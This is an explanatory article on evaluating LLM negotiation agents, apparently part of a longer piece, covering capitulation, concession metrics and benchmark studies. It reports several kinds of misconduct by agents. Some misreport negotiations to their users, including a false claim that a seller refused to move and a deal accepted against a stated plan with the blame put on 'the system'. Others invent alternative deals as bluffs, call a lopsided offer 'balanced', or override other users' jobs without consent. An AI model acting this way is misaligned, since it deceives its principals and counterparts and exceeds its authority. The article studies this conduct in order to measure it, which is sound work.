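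An impasse also does not prove that the agent recognised that no deal was possible. Claude Opus 4.7 walked away from only 7.5% of the negotiations with no zone of possible agreement. In the other 92.5%, it kept making offers within its limit until the scripted counterpart left. This did not harm its principal, because continuing to talk carried no penalty. But a human seller who badly wanted the sale might have kept up the pressure for far longer than ten rounds.

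GPT-4o-mini did the reverse, walking away from all 600 impossible deals but also from 48% of the possible ones. In one case, it was a seller that could accept as little as 30.9, and the buyer could pay up to 51.6. It opened at 90 and quit after one counter-offer. Its perfect record of rejecting impossible deals is therefore not evidence of good judgement.

An agent can also keep to its limit and still make a bad deal if the limit is wrong. In an extension of the benchmark, the agent resells what it buys, and the score is its profit. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed there. The limit may explain some of these losses. Its formula includes the resale price, the delivery cost and a minimum margin, but leaves out a fixed overhead on each deal. If the margin is 5 and the overhead is 20, an agent that buys a single unit at its limit loses 15 without breaching it.

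Small errors also add up. In another extension, each agent starts with $100 and makes 50 consecutive purchases while paying running costs. Five of the seven models ended with $380 to $443. Grok 4.20 ended with $110 on average and went bankrupt in one of its four runs, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in two of four. Four runs per model are too few to estimate the amounts precisely.

### Losing money to words

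Two pairs of families allow a fairly clean test of whether a counterpart's words affect the agent. Candid and Taciturn counterparts follow the same pricing rules, and so do Expressive and Strategic ones. In each pair, the first reveals its stance in its messages and the second stays noncommittal.

All 13 models had a lower surplus efficiency with the informative messages than with the noncommittal ones. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, and it was statistically significant for nine models. The informative messages should have helped the agents bargain better, because a conciliatory counterpart rewards firmness and an aggressive one punishes it, and the messages indicated which kind the agent was facing.

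Zhang and colleagues then removed the messages for three models. Claude Opus 4.6's share in closed deals rose from 67.8% to 71.8%, and Grok 4.20's rose from 59.6% to 63.5%, with almost no change in how many deals they closed. GPT-4o-mini's smaller gain could be due to chance, and in a later experiment the model did slightly better *with* messages.

This is close to the test of tone described earlier, in which the seller's words change but its offers don't. Here the prices can still diverge because the script responds to what the agent does, but the rules that set them are the same. The researchers' explanation is that warm messages lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes them bargain badly. Only the first would be a sign of conceding to please, and the comparison can't separate the two because it pools friendly, neutral and hostile messages. A model might also have believed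 a seller who said it could barely lower its price, which would be gullibility.

Looking at warm and hostile messages separately would help. Messages in the Adversarial family are always hostile, and removing them raised Claude's efficiency by 6.5 points and Grok's by 6, so at least some of the damage seems to come from pressure rather than charm. But the version without messages had only 40 negotiations per family, too few to be confident about a difference of this size.

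The effect shrank for all eleven models when the agents bargained over Amazon products and could see a reference price. Three models no longer lost anything, and GPT-5.5's loss fell from 7.2 points to 0.4. Giving an agent independent evidence of an item's value may be a simple way to make it less sensitive to talk.

### Telling the agent what it didn't know

An agent can leave money on the table because it gives in, or because it doesn't know how much it could get. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 more and more information about the counterpart. The table shows its surplus efficiency at each step:

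| What GPT-5 knew about the counterpart | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.8% | 52.2% |
| The formulas it follows | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Also its family | 60.8% | 58.5% |
| Also its urgency and stance | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Also its limit | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Once GPT-5 knew the limit, it left its counterpart only 3% of the surplus. A model with a strong wish to please would presumably have left more. The messages also made no difference. GPT-5's earlier restraint looks like ordinary caution about a limit it didn't know.

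However, GPT-5 also knew by then that it was facing a set of formulas, and it might have been gentler with a person. The second row of the table gives some idea of how much this matters. There, GPT-5 had the formulas but not the limit, and its efficiency rose by only about 5 points, some of which must come from the useful information in the formulas. A stricter test would reveal the limit and describe the counterpart as human.

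Knowing the counterpart's limit hardly helped GPT-4o-mini. In negotiations without messages, its efficiency was 18% when it knew the limit, slightly lower than when it didn't. With the limit known, it closed about 59% of the feasible deals and kept 31% of the surplus in them. It probably kept so little because it couldn't turn the information into a plan, not because it capitulated. A model prone to giving in wouldn't have turned down four in ten feasible deals.

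For some other models, the researchers split the gap between the agent's results and those of a reference program into three parts. They first gave the agent the correct probabilities for each hidden property. Any improvement meant that the agent had drawn poor conclusions from the evidence. They then gave it the true values, and any further improvement reflected uncertainty that even perfect reasoning would have left. The remaining gap came from not using the information well.

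An agent that gives in knowingly should still have a gap to the reference after it learns the true values. Claude Opus 4.7 had none and slightly outperformed the reference. Grok 4.20 also had none, since the correct probabilities closed 18% of its gap and the true values closed the other 82%. For Claude Opus 4.6, 29% of the gap remained, which may partly reflect a tendency to yield, although poor planning would have the same effect. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% remained.

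Better instructions also helped. Zhang and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite GPT-5's strategy instructions, keeping the changes that worked. On new cases, GPT-5's score rose from 0.674 to 0.776. This score gives full marks for walking away when there is no zone of possible agreement, so it isn't comparable with surplus efficiency. The improved agent kept more of the surplus but closed fewer deals. Its principal could therefore correct at least part of GPT-5's original softness by telling it how to bargain, though some of the advice may suit only this counterpart.

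### What would perfect play look like?

The reference program is an attempt to calculate the best possible play. It works backwards from the last round, when turning down an acceptable offer gains nothing. In each earlier round, it compares accepting the current price with making a new offer, whose value is

chance of acceptance × gain + chance of a counter-offer × value of the next round.

If the counterpart walks out, the gain is zero. The program averages over all the possible types of counterpart, weighting each by how likely it is given the counterpart's behaviour so far.

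A buyer who negotiates perfectly can still give up part of the surplus. Suppose the seller accepts any price at or above its limit, and the buyer of the machine has one offer left and thinks that limit is equally likely to be 60 or 75. Offering 60 gains the buyer 40 half the time, or 20 on average, while offering 75 gains 25 for certain, so the buyer should offer 75. If the seller's limit is 60, the buyer has given up 15 of a surplus of 40, more than a third, without making a mistake.

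Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76% as much as the reference and Doubao 57%. These figures probably exaggerate the agents' mistakes. The reference has the exact formulas behind the counterpart's behaviour and the labels from which the language model writes the messages, while the agents have only the messages. Zhang and colleagues also say in their results that the reference has full information. If that includes the counterpart's limit, part of the gap would come from the agents lacking that information.

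The reference is also the best strategy only against this script. A real supplier might take offence at an opening offer that carries no penalty with the script, or might remember a generous buyer the following year. An agent that falls short of the reference because it is more polite than necessary could be doing what its principal wants.

### What one price can't reveal

Under the benchmark's rules, a buyer's offers can only stay the same or rise, and a seller's can only stay the same or fall. This keeps the bargaining orderly, but a buyer that discovers a fault in the machine should be able to lower its offer, and the benchmark would count that as an error. The buyer also couldn't withdraw a generous offer after the seller failed to respond.

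The agents also negotiate only over price, so an agent can't get anything else in return for accepting a worse one. The benchmark can detect when an agent breaches its limit and measure how much it gives up within that limit, but it can't detect when an agent drops something its principal asked for, such as fast delivery.

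## Can the sequence of offers show whether a concession was paid for?

When price is the only issue, a seller can reciprocate a buyer's higher offer only by lowering its own price. With several issues, it can also reciprocate with faster delivery or a longer warranty, but the final contract may not show whether it did.

Suppose two agents each buy the machine from the opening section, which is worth 100 to the company with ordinary delivery and 130 with fast delivery. The seller's limit is 60, and fast delivery costs it 10. One agent, the trader, offers 80 with ordinary delivery, then 95 on condition that delivery is fast. The other, the yielder, starts by offering 80 with fast delivery. It raises its offer to 88 when the seller complains, and to 95 when the seller complains again. Both agents end with the same contract, in which the buyer gains 35 and the seller 25.

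Both agents paid an extra 15, but the trader got delivery worth 30 in return and the yielder got nothing, although the seller would still have gained 10 from the yielder's opening offer. The company is equally well off in both cases, so an outcome score should rate them equally. But the offers are evidence of what each agent would do next time, and a seller who kept complaining might get far more than 95 from the yielder.

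### Six kinds of move

Researchers in automated negotiation studied sequences of offers before language models could bargain. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov, in *Let’s dans!*, noted that evaluations usually looked at how good and fair the agreement was, and proposed analysing the pattern of bids as well. They sort each change of offer by what it does to both parties' utility. Here is an example of each kind of step, with the buyer making the offers:

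| Step | Change of offer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 80, ordinary → 95, ordinary | 20 → 5 | 20 → 35 |
| Selfish | 80, ordinary → 70, ordinary | 20 → 30 | 20 → 10 |
| Fortunate | 80, ordinary → 95, fast | 20 → 35 | 20 → 25 |
| Nice | 80, ordinary → 110, fast | 20 → 20 | 20 → 40 |
| Unfortunate | 95, fast → 80, ordinary | 35 → 20 | 25 → 20 |
| Silent | 80, ordinary → 80, ordinary | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |

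The trader made one fortunate step and the yielder made two concession steps, so the classification distinguishes two sales that can't be told apart from the contract alone. It also detects when an agent asks for fast delivery and then drops the demand, provided the agent had included the demand in an offer.

The size of a step matters too. An agent that moves from 80 with ordinary delivery to 115 with fast delivery makes a concession step that costs it 5, because it pays 35 more for something worth 30. Raising its offer from 80 to 85 and getting nothing in return is also a concession step that costs it 5. A nice step costs the principal nothing, but an evaluator who tracked only the buyer's gain would miss that, in the table, the seller gets all 20 of the value that fast delivery creates.

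A concession step can still be part of an exchange if the seller then concedes too. *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker) points out that how much a party is willing to concede depends largely on its opponent, who may return a concession or not move at all. An evaluator could therefore run the same agent against a seller who matches its concessions and against one who never moves. If the agent concedes just as much to the seller who never moves, it isn't trading concessions.

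### Ten terms of a car sale

Cosentino and colleagues scored individual moves in the simulated car sales from the opening section. The agents negotiate price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. For each negotiation, the researchers randomly assign each agent private weights for these terms.

The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions: neither side knew what the other wanted, only the buyer knew, only the seller knew, or both did. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to use them as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. Qwen3-235B played both sides, and they later repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

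After each change of offer they compute two numbers. One is the concession towards the counterpart, which measures how far the offer moved towards what the agent *believes* the counterpart wants. To find out what it believes, they have a language model read the agent's reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The other is the agent's own gain on its top priorities:

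concession = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the terms that the trace mentions

own gain = average of *s* × Δ over the agent's top priorities

Here Δ is the change in a term as a fraction of the range the agent may offer. The direction *d* is +1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants more of the term and −1 if it believes the counterpart wants less. The direction *s* is +1 if the agent itself wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

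Suppose a seller may offer prices from $25,000 to $55,000 and trade-in allowances from zero to $10,000. Its top three priorities are a high price, a low allowance and late delivery. It cuts the price from $43,000 to $40,000, cuts the allowance from $6,000 to $4,000 and leaves delivery alone. Its trace mentions that the buyer wants a lower price and a higher allowance. The price has changed by −3/30, or −0.10, and the allowance by −2/10, or −0.20. This gives

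concession = max(0, −1 × −0.10) + max(0, 1 × −0.20) = 0.10

own gain = (1 × −0.10 + −1 × −0.20 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.033

By these measures, the seller conceded on price and more than made up for it. If it had left the allowance at $6,000, it would have got nothing in return for the concession, and its own gain would have been −0.033.

In dollars, though, the original change leaves the seller $1,000 worse off, since it receives $3,000 less for the new car and pays $2,000 less for the old one. Its own gain is positive because $2,000 is a larger share of the allowance's range than $3,000 is of the price's. Utility in the experiment depends on the random weights, not dollars, but own gain ignores the size of these weights and counts all top priorities equally. If the seller's weight is 0.4 for price and 0.1 for the allowance, its utility falls by 0.02 (0.4 × −0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = −0.02). Multiplying each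 change by its weight when calculating own gain would fix this.

### Knowing what the buyer wants

An agent that knows what its counterpart wants should be able to charge for it. The results show little sign of this. On the scale in the table, 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal contract:

| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Impasses |
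|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the *buyer's* utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is only 1.7 times its standard error. With DeepSeek-R1, the seller lost only 0.016, while the buyer gained 0.070. So there is good evidence that the seller's knowledge helped the buyer in the deals they made, and weaker evidence that it hurt the seller.

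These averages leave out impasses, which were more common when only the seller was informed. If we count each impasse as zero, the buyer's average is 0.57 when neither side is informed and 0.56 when the seller is, so the buyer no longer does better when the seller is informed. The seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31. But the impasse rates are unreliable. Cosentino and colleagues ran the uninformed condition a second time as part of another experiment, and only 5% of those negotiations ended without a deal.

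The traces show that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, and the sellers then moved their offers towards what the buyers wanted. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior sold at almost the same price as sellers who got their way, with an average difference of less than $1,000. Buyers could still have given something else in return, for instance by accepting later delivery, which a price comparison wouldn't show.

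When an agent made a concession, its own gain on that turn was usually near zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. DeepSeek-R1's sellers, like Qwen's, conceded without compensation, but its buyers also accommodated the sellers, whereas Qwen's buyers held back.

These results cover only two models and one kind of sale, so they don't show that language models are generally soft sellers. Part of the gap between buyers and sellers probably comes from the price ranges the researchers chose. Both sides can accept prices from $25,000 to $45,000. At $35,000, the middle of that range, the buyer is 40% of the way from its worst price to its best, but the seller is only 33% of the way.

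The agents' instructions also encouraged them to yield. They included the line "Making a deal is important!" and the advice that any deal above the agent's reservation value is better than none. The researchers set that value at the worst contract within the agent's permitted ranges. An agent could therefore give up nearly everything and still follow its instructions, and a false agreement was impossible. But both sides had these instructions, so the instructions don't explain why Qwen's sellers yielded more than its buyers.

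### Making the agents state their trades

If the agents can identify what to ask for but don't ask, a template might help. In another experiment, Cosentino and colleagues had both agents fill in a plan before each offer, naming something to concede and something to demand, and then completing the sentence "I'll give them ___ IF they give me ___".

Individual offers looked more strategic, but the contracts were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Impasses rose from 13% to 20%, but this may be chance, since two runs of the same uninformed condition differed by eight points and the rise with DeepSeek-R1 was only from 11% to 13%.

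Offers that are each sensible trades can still work against each other. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include accessories but wanted the allowance back at $5,000. Each offer paired a concession with a demand, but the seller ignored the down payment the buyer had just offered for the higher allowance. An evaluator who scored each offer separately would have called the template an improvement.

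### What does a gain near zero mean?

Own gain includes the loss from a concession whenever the conceded term is one of the agent's priorities. If the seller in the example cuts the price by $3,000 and the trade-in allowance by $1,000, both terms change by −0.10. The seller wants a high price but a low allowance, so the loss on price cancels the gain on the allowance, and its own gain is zero. On the study's scale, the concession has been fully compensated. Zero can also mean that the agent gave away something unimportant and got nothing important back. Cosentino and his co-authors read averages near zero as a lack of compensation, but an average near zero is consistent with both cases.

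Even a negative average can be normal. The changes in an agent's offers over a whole negotiation add up to the difference between its last offer and its first. Suppose price is a seller's only priority and it sells for $40,000. If it opened at $50,000, its own gains add up to −10/30, or −0.33. If it opened at $41,000, they add up to −0.03. Own gain therefore gives a better score to the seller that opened lower, although both got the same price. Comparing both sides' movements over the same stretch of the negotiation would be more informative. A seller that comes down by $10,000 has been part of an exchange if the buyer goes up by $10,000 over that stretch, but not if the buyer stays put.

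Looking at a longer stretch of offers also helps when one side returns a concession later. If the seller cuts its price in one offer and the buyer accepts slower delivery two offers later, scoring each turn separately makes the price cut look unreciprocated. The return may even come after the contract. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that bargain over their places in an execution order, describes agents that ask for flexibility now and offer to raise their bids in a future round as thanks. An evaluator should count such a promise only to the extent that the agent has reason to expect the counterpart to keep it. If the promise is worth 15 and has an even chance of being kept, it makes up for a concession of 7.5.

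The measure of concession has a different weakness, because it counts only the terms the trace mentions. An agent that gives away an extended warranty without writing about it has conceded nothing by this measure. Informed agents have more preferences to write about, so the measure may pick up more of their concessions. This could partly explain why the informed side's concessions looked the least compensated.

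The reasons a trace mentions may not be the ones that caused the offer. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined cases in which a hint had influenced a model's answer and checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. DeepSeek-R1, the model in the second set of car sales, left the hint unacknowledged in about one case in four, compared with 61% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. The later figure is probably lower because the hints were more explicit, the model had been updated and the judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement, so even this estimate depends on who judges the trace.

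*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often kept writing out reasoning after they had settled on an answer. A seller agent might likewise write that the buyer needs a lower price when it had already settled on one for another reason. Asking the agent afterwards may not help. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models often don't acknowledge reasoning that did shape their answers.

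In an experiment, researchers know both sides' preference weights, so they can calculate what each offer is worth to each party without the traces, as Hindriks and colleagues do. They need the traces only to find out whether an agent knew what it was giving away. Outside an experiment, the weights are uncertain. The agents in Anthropic's book swap often misjudged which books their owners preferred, and an evaluator relying on similar guesses would often mistake a good trade for a bad one.

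Both models in the car sales date from the first half of 2025, so the results are also weak evidence about how current models bargain.

### Measuring the offers alone

Other recent studies calculate the pace of concessions without reading the agents' reasoning. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games with eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In some negotiations, a simulated user could brief the agent, answer its questions and approve or reject the deal, while in others the agent had only written instructions. The researchers calculated the pace by dividing the difference between an agent's opening and final offers by the number of offers it made after the opening.

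Agents with a user conceded less per offer in six of the seven games, and their payouts were 13.7% higher on average. The payouts didn't rise when the user sent only replies such as "I'll leave it to you", so the improvement came from what users told their agents.

A smaller concession per offer doesn't mean a smaller concession overall. A buyer that goes from 60 to 80 concedes 10 each time if it takes two further offers and 5 each time if it takes four, but it pays 80 either way. Agents with a user made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 without one. The pace of concessions was also only weakly related to payout. The typical correlation was 0.18 for agents with a user and indistinguishable from zero for those without one. More ambitious openings, which lower the sum of an agent's own gains in the car sales, had a correlation of 0.39 with payout.

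Quick agreement isn't a reliable sign of capitulation either. In the supply-chain negotiations that Liang and Xu studied, delay costs money, and theory predicts that rational parties will agree within two rounds whenever a deal is worthwhile.

The shape of the sequence can be just as ambiguous. *LLM Rationalis?* calculates an index of rigidity that is 0 if an agent keeps conceding at more than a set pace and approaches 1 if it hardly ever does. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has a category for agents that concede in small steps. In its example, Claude Haiku 4.5 first demands 18 points, and the two sides' figures then converge from 8 and 15 to 9 and 14 and finally 10 and 13. The category includes both this sequence, which looks like an ordinary compromise, and agents whose demands fall to zero.

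Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, compares each of an agent's decisions with what a fixed program would have done in the same situation. The program gathers information, opens with a position that favours its principal and concedes only after it has exhausted the better options. An agent's "due diligence" is the share of its decisions that match the program's. A separate score measures how much of the available value the agent obtained. An agent that accepts a first offer that happens to be good scores well on value but badly on diligence, and Microsoft calls such an agent lucky.

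In the benchmark's price negotiations, GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores in 95% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were diligent in about 90% of cases but still got little or none of the surplus. This may be partly because an agent counts as diligent if it matches the program in at least half of its decisions, so it can make most decisions properly and still give in at the moment that determines the price.

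The benchmark can't show whether an agent got something in return for a concession, because the other side has nothing to offer in return. The agents negotiate over either a single price or a meeting time, and the researchers gave the two sides exactly opposite preferences for meeting times.

### Can a model audit the conversation?

Offers alone don't show whether the seller gave a good reason or whether the principal agreed to a sacrifice. Finding out requires reading the messages, and when there are thousands of negotiations, another language model usually does the reading.

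Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read both the negotiation and the agent's private conversation with its user. In 13% of negotiations with a user, it found that the agent had misreported the negotiation to the user. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one sale, an agent urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller had refused to lower its price, but the seller had never said that. In another, the agent told its user that it would make a counter-offer, accepted the seller's proposal instead, and blamed "the system".

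Cases like these matter for defining capitulation. A concession that the principal approves is legitimate, but approval means little if the agent obtained it with a false report. An evaluator can't detect this from outcome scores, since misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, or by checking only whether the user clicked "consent".

To test how far such a judge can be trusted, the researchers compared four models' labels with those that one researcher had given 229 turns by hand. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a judge finds every real case and raises no false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.898, and the other three scored between 0.156 and 0.463. Sol's score may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked it as the best of the four on those same turns. The score also measures agreement with only one person.

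Judges do best when the failure is obvious. *Echoing* (2025) used a model to look for agents that abandon their role and start copying their partner. The model's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Giving in is harder to identify. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents divided resources that both needed for private projects. One of the paper's labels, "coordination withdrawal", applies when an agent retreats from a valuable and feasible plan because it fears conflict or failure, or because its partner issues an ultimatum. This comes close to capitulation. People applied the label to 42.5% of a sample of 40 rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with general instructions, applied it to only 20% (kappa 0.40), while Claude Opus 4.6, with more specialised instructions, applied it to 47.5%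 (kappa 0.70). The estimated frequency can therefore more than double depending on the judge and its instructions.

An example from the study shows why people and models might disagree. Two agents each want six of ten units of stone. One suggests five each "as a middle ground", and the other agrees. The judge labelled this a withdrawal because the agents hadn't compared the more valuable plans. But the instructions exclude feasible splits that both sides explicitly agree to and carry out, and this was arguably one. The judge also saw each round's efficiency before choosing a label, which makes it more likely to label a round a withdrawal when the result was poor. An evaluator who wants to know whether withdrawals *cause* poor results should therefore hide the outcome from the judge.

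People find fine distinctions hard too. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), annotators chose from four options to describe what a model did with its claim after a user disagreed. The judge's kappa with a human annotator was 0.52, about the same as the 0.54 between two humans. On the cases where both humans agreed, the judge chose the same option only 45% of the time, but this rose to 85% when the question was only whether the model had kept or dropped its claim. It is therefore safer to ask a judge "Did the agent drop its demand for fast delivery?" than "How accommodating was this reply?"

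A model may still label bargaining tactics better than crowd workers, the usual alternative. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared labels for 128 messages from the strategy game Diplomacy. The models' labels agreed moderately with those of three experts, while the crowd workers' labels agreed with the experts' much less.

When capitulation is rare, even an accurate judge's flags are often wrong. Suppose 5% of an agent's turns contain a concession made for nothing in return, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the other turns. Of every 1,000 turns, it flags 45 correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

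If the agents make their offers in a structured form, a program can calculate what each one gave up and received, and the judge only has to read the turns where the agent lost something. The program can also catch misleading descriptions. An agent in *SCARCE* that has lost a bid may call its inevitable place in the order a "concession". A judge that reads only the messages might believe it, but a program that compares the agent's position before and after the message would find that the agent gave up nothing.

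## Can surrender be penalised without rewarding stubbornness?

Penalising uncompensated concessions can encourage stubbornness in some negotiations and needless generosity in others. Suppose an evaluator scores the agent buying the machine by its gain, minus 1 for every unit it concedes for nothing. The agent has offered 70, and the seller's limit turns out to be 85. Raising the offer to 85 would gain the company 15, but the penalty would also be 15, so the agent would score no better than if it had walked away. With a penalty of 2 per unit, walking away would score higher. The agent could also avoid the penalty by opening at 95, because it would then have no need to concede.

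Scoring an agent by its principal's gain across all negotiations, with an impasse counted as zero, avoids rewarding stubbornness, because an agent that holds out too long loses deals and its score falls. But the score still ignores everyone else, which is the main objection to scoring agents by what they win. An agent may raise its score by bluffing, or by taking a larger share of a smaller total, while the other side bears the loss.

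### Pricing good deals out of reach

Recent models sometimes bargain so hard that worthwhile deals fail. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in an auction, a barter game and a negotiation over one price. They told every agent to maximise its own gain and varied how much each agent knew about the others.

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one unit, and all six submit a single price at the same time. A program pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next-highest bid with the next-lowest ask, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and trading stops at the first pair that fails this test. With coarse information, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. With full information, they knew the exact figures. The table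 shows how much of the possible joint surplus copies of the same model achieved over 30 markets:

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would have achieved more than 99% of the surplus. Surplus was lost because, with full information, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Suppose the machine's buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60. If the buyer bids 85 and the seller asks 75, they trade at 80. If each learns the other's limit and tries to exploit it, the buyer might bid 65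 and the seller might ask 95, so they don't trade and the surplus of 40 is lost.

The damage was greatest in markets with wide margins, where there was most to gain. With full information, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades in these markets, and the tenth completed the same number. Pairing different models didn't solve the problem, since all six combinations Erdogan and colleagues tried lost between 4.9 and 14.6 points.

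A gain score that counts failed trades as zero would penalise these agents. But the auction allowed no second offer, and negotiators who could see that their prices didn't meet might have moved them closer together.

### A larger share of less

When only the price is at stake, a hard bargainer can take more without shrinking the joint surplus. Barter involves no money, so taking more can mean exchanging quantities of goods that reduce the joint surplus. In one barter game, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 with coarse information swapped two units of one good for two of another, which gave the highest possible joint surplus. With full information, one agent gave one unit and received two, and the joint surplus fell to 75% of the maximum.

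For example, suppose each unit is worth 1 to its owner and 4 to the other side. If the agents swap two units for two, each gains 8 − 2 = 6, for a total of 12. If one agent gives one unit and gets two, it gains 8 − 1 = 7, but the other gains only 4 − 2 = 2, for a total of 9. The greedy agent does slightly better for its principal than it would in the even swap, but leaves the other side 4 worse off.

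GPT-6 Sol did this often enough to affect its averages. In markets where the second agent had the better opportunity for such trades, full information raised that agent's gain by 11.1% of the maximum joint surplus and lowered the first agent's by 22.5%. An evaluator who scored only the second agent would have recorded an improvement.

Penalising agents for each greedy offer has the same weakness as counting concessions. With full information, GPT-6 Luna also made more counteroffers that helped itself and shrank the total, yet its joint surplus rose from 68.9% to 79.0%. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6% across all its markets, with both sides better off on average, despite the bad trade above. Knowing the exact values also helped these agents find better exchanges, and this help mattered more as trading became more complicated. With ten goods instead of two, full information raised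 the joint surplus for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

### Waiting for the last offer

In the negotiations over one price, a tough agent can make its counterpart look weak. A buyer and a seller exchange up to six messages, and the sixth can only be an acceptance or a rejection, so whoever writes the fifth can issue an ultimatum.

With full information, GPT-5.1 used this last chance to make an offer in 56.7% of negotiations, compared with 16.7% with coarse information. In about three quarters of those offers, it demanded a larger share than it had before. Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100% with full information, but its deals became extremely uneven. Erdogan and colleagues score a deal by the product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an equal split gets 1. Grok's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17, slightly below the 0.19 for a 95–5 split.

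Penalising the agent that accepts the 5 would be a mistake, because by then it is in a one-shot ultimatum game. Training agents to refuse such deals would replace lopsided contracts with impasses. A principal who negotiates often might want a reputation for refusing, but then the evaluator should test whether refusing earns better offers later.

A negotiator can also make a tough offer sound fair. In one barter negotiation, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even deal. Scoring only the final deal would have missed the misleading claim, and would have rewarded it if the other agent had believed it.

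### Stubborn about a number

Older evidence of toughness is harder to interpret. In the house sale from *LLM Rationalis?*, the seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. People settled at about $230,000. The researchers then gave four OpenAI models versions of the sale in which one side or both had more or less bargaining power, for example because the buyer had other houses to choose from or the seller needed to sell in a recession. These are some of the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had information about the house and its neighbourhood:

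| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Power hardly affected two of the models, and it had the opposite of the expected effect on o4-mini, whose sellers got more when they were weak than when they were strong. But the same model played both sides, so in every deal at $235,000 the seller held firm and the buyer gave up the whole surplus. The results are better evidence that models fix on particular numbers than that they are too tough.

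One of those numbers may have come from the prompt. In the versions with unequal power, the buyer's prompt named $225,000 as its target, so a buyer that opened there was following instructions. The comparison with people is also limited because they took part only in the original sale. They settled near the middle of the zone, but nobody tested whether they would have adjusted to a recession or a rival house.

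Bluffing is a clearer sign of excessive toughness. In the original sale, o4-mini invented an alternative deal 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. A score based on gains rewards a bluff that the other side believes.

### Stalling and overriding

When many agents share something, failing to act can look like refusing to give way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which every user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served all the users. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 64% and 32%.

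Most of the stalling was inaction rather than hard bargaining, and a penalty for stubbornness would have little effect on an agent that never took a position. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a team leader to direct the others helped at every team size.

Overriding, in which an agent stops or shrinks other users' jobs without their consent, is closer to what critics of tough agents fear. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Trials with overriding usually had better group scores than trials of the same scenario without it. Scoring agents on the group's total instead of their own gain would therefore not necessarily discourage them from overriding other people's requests.

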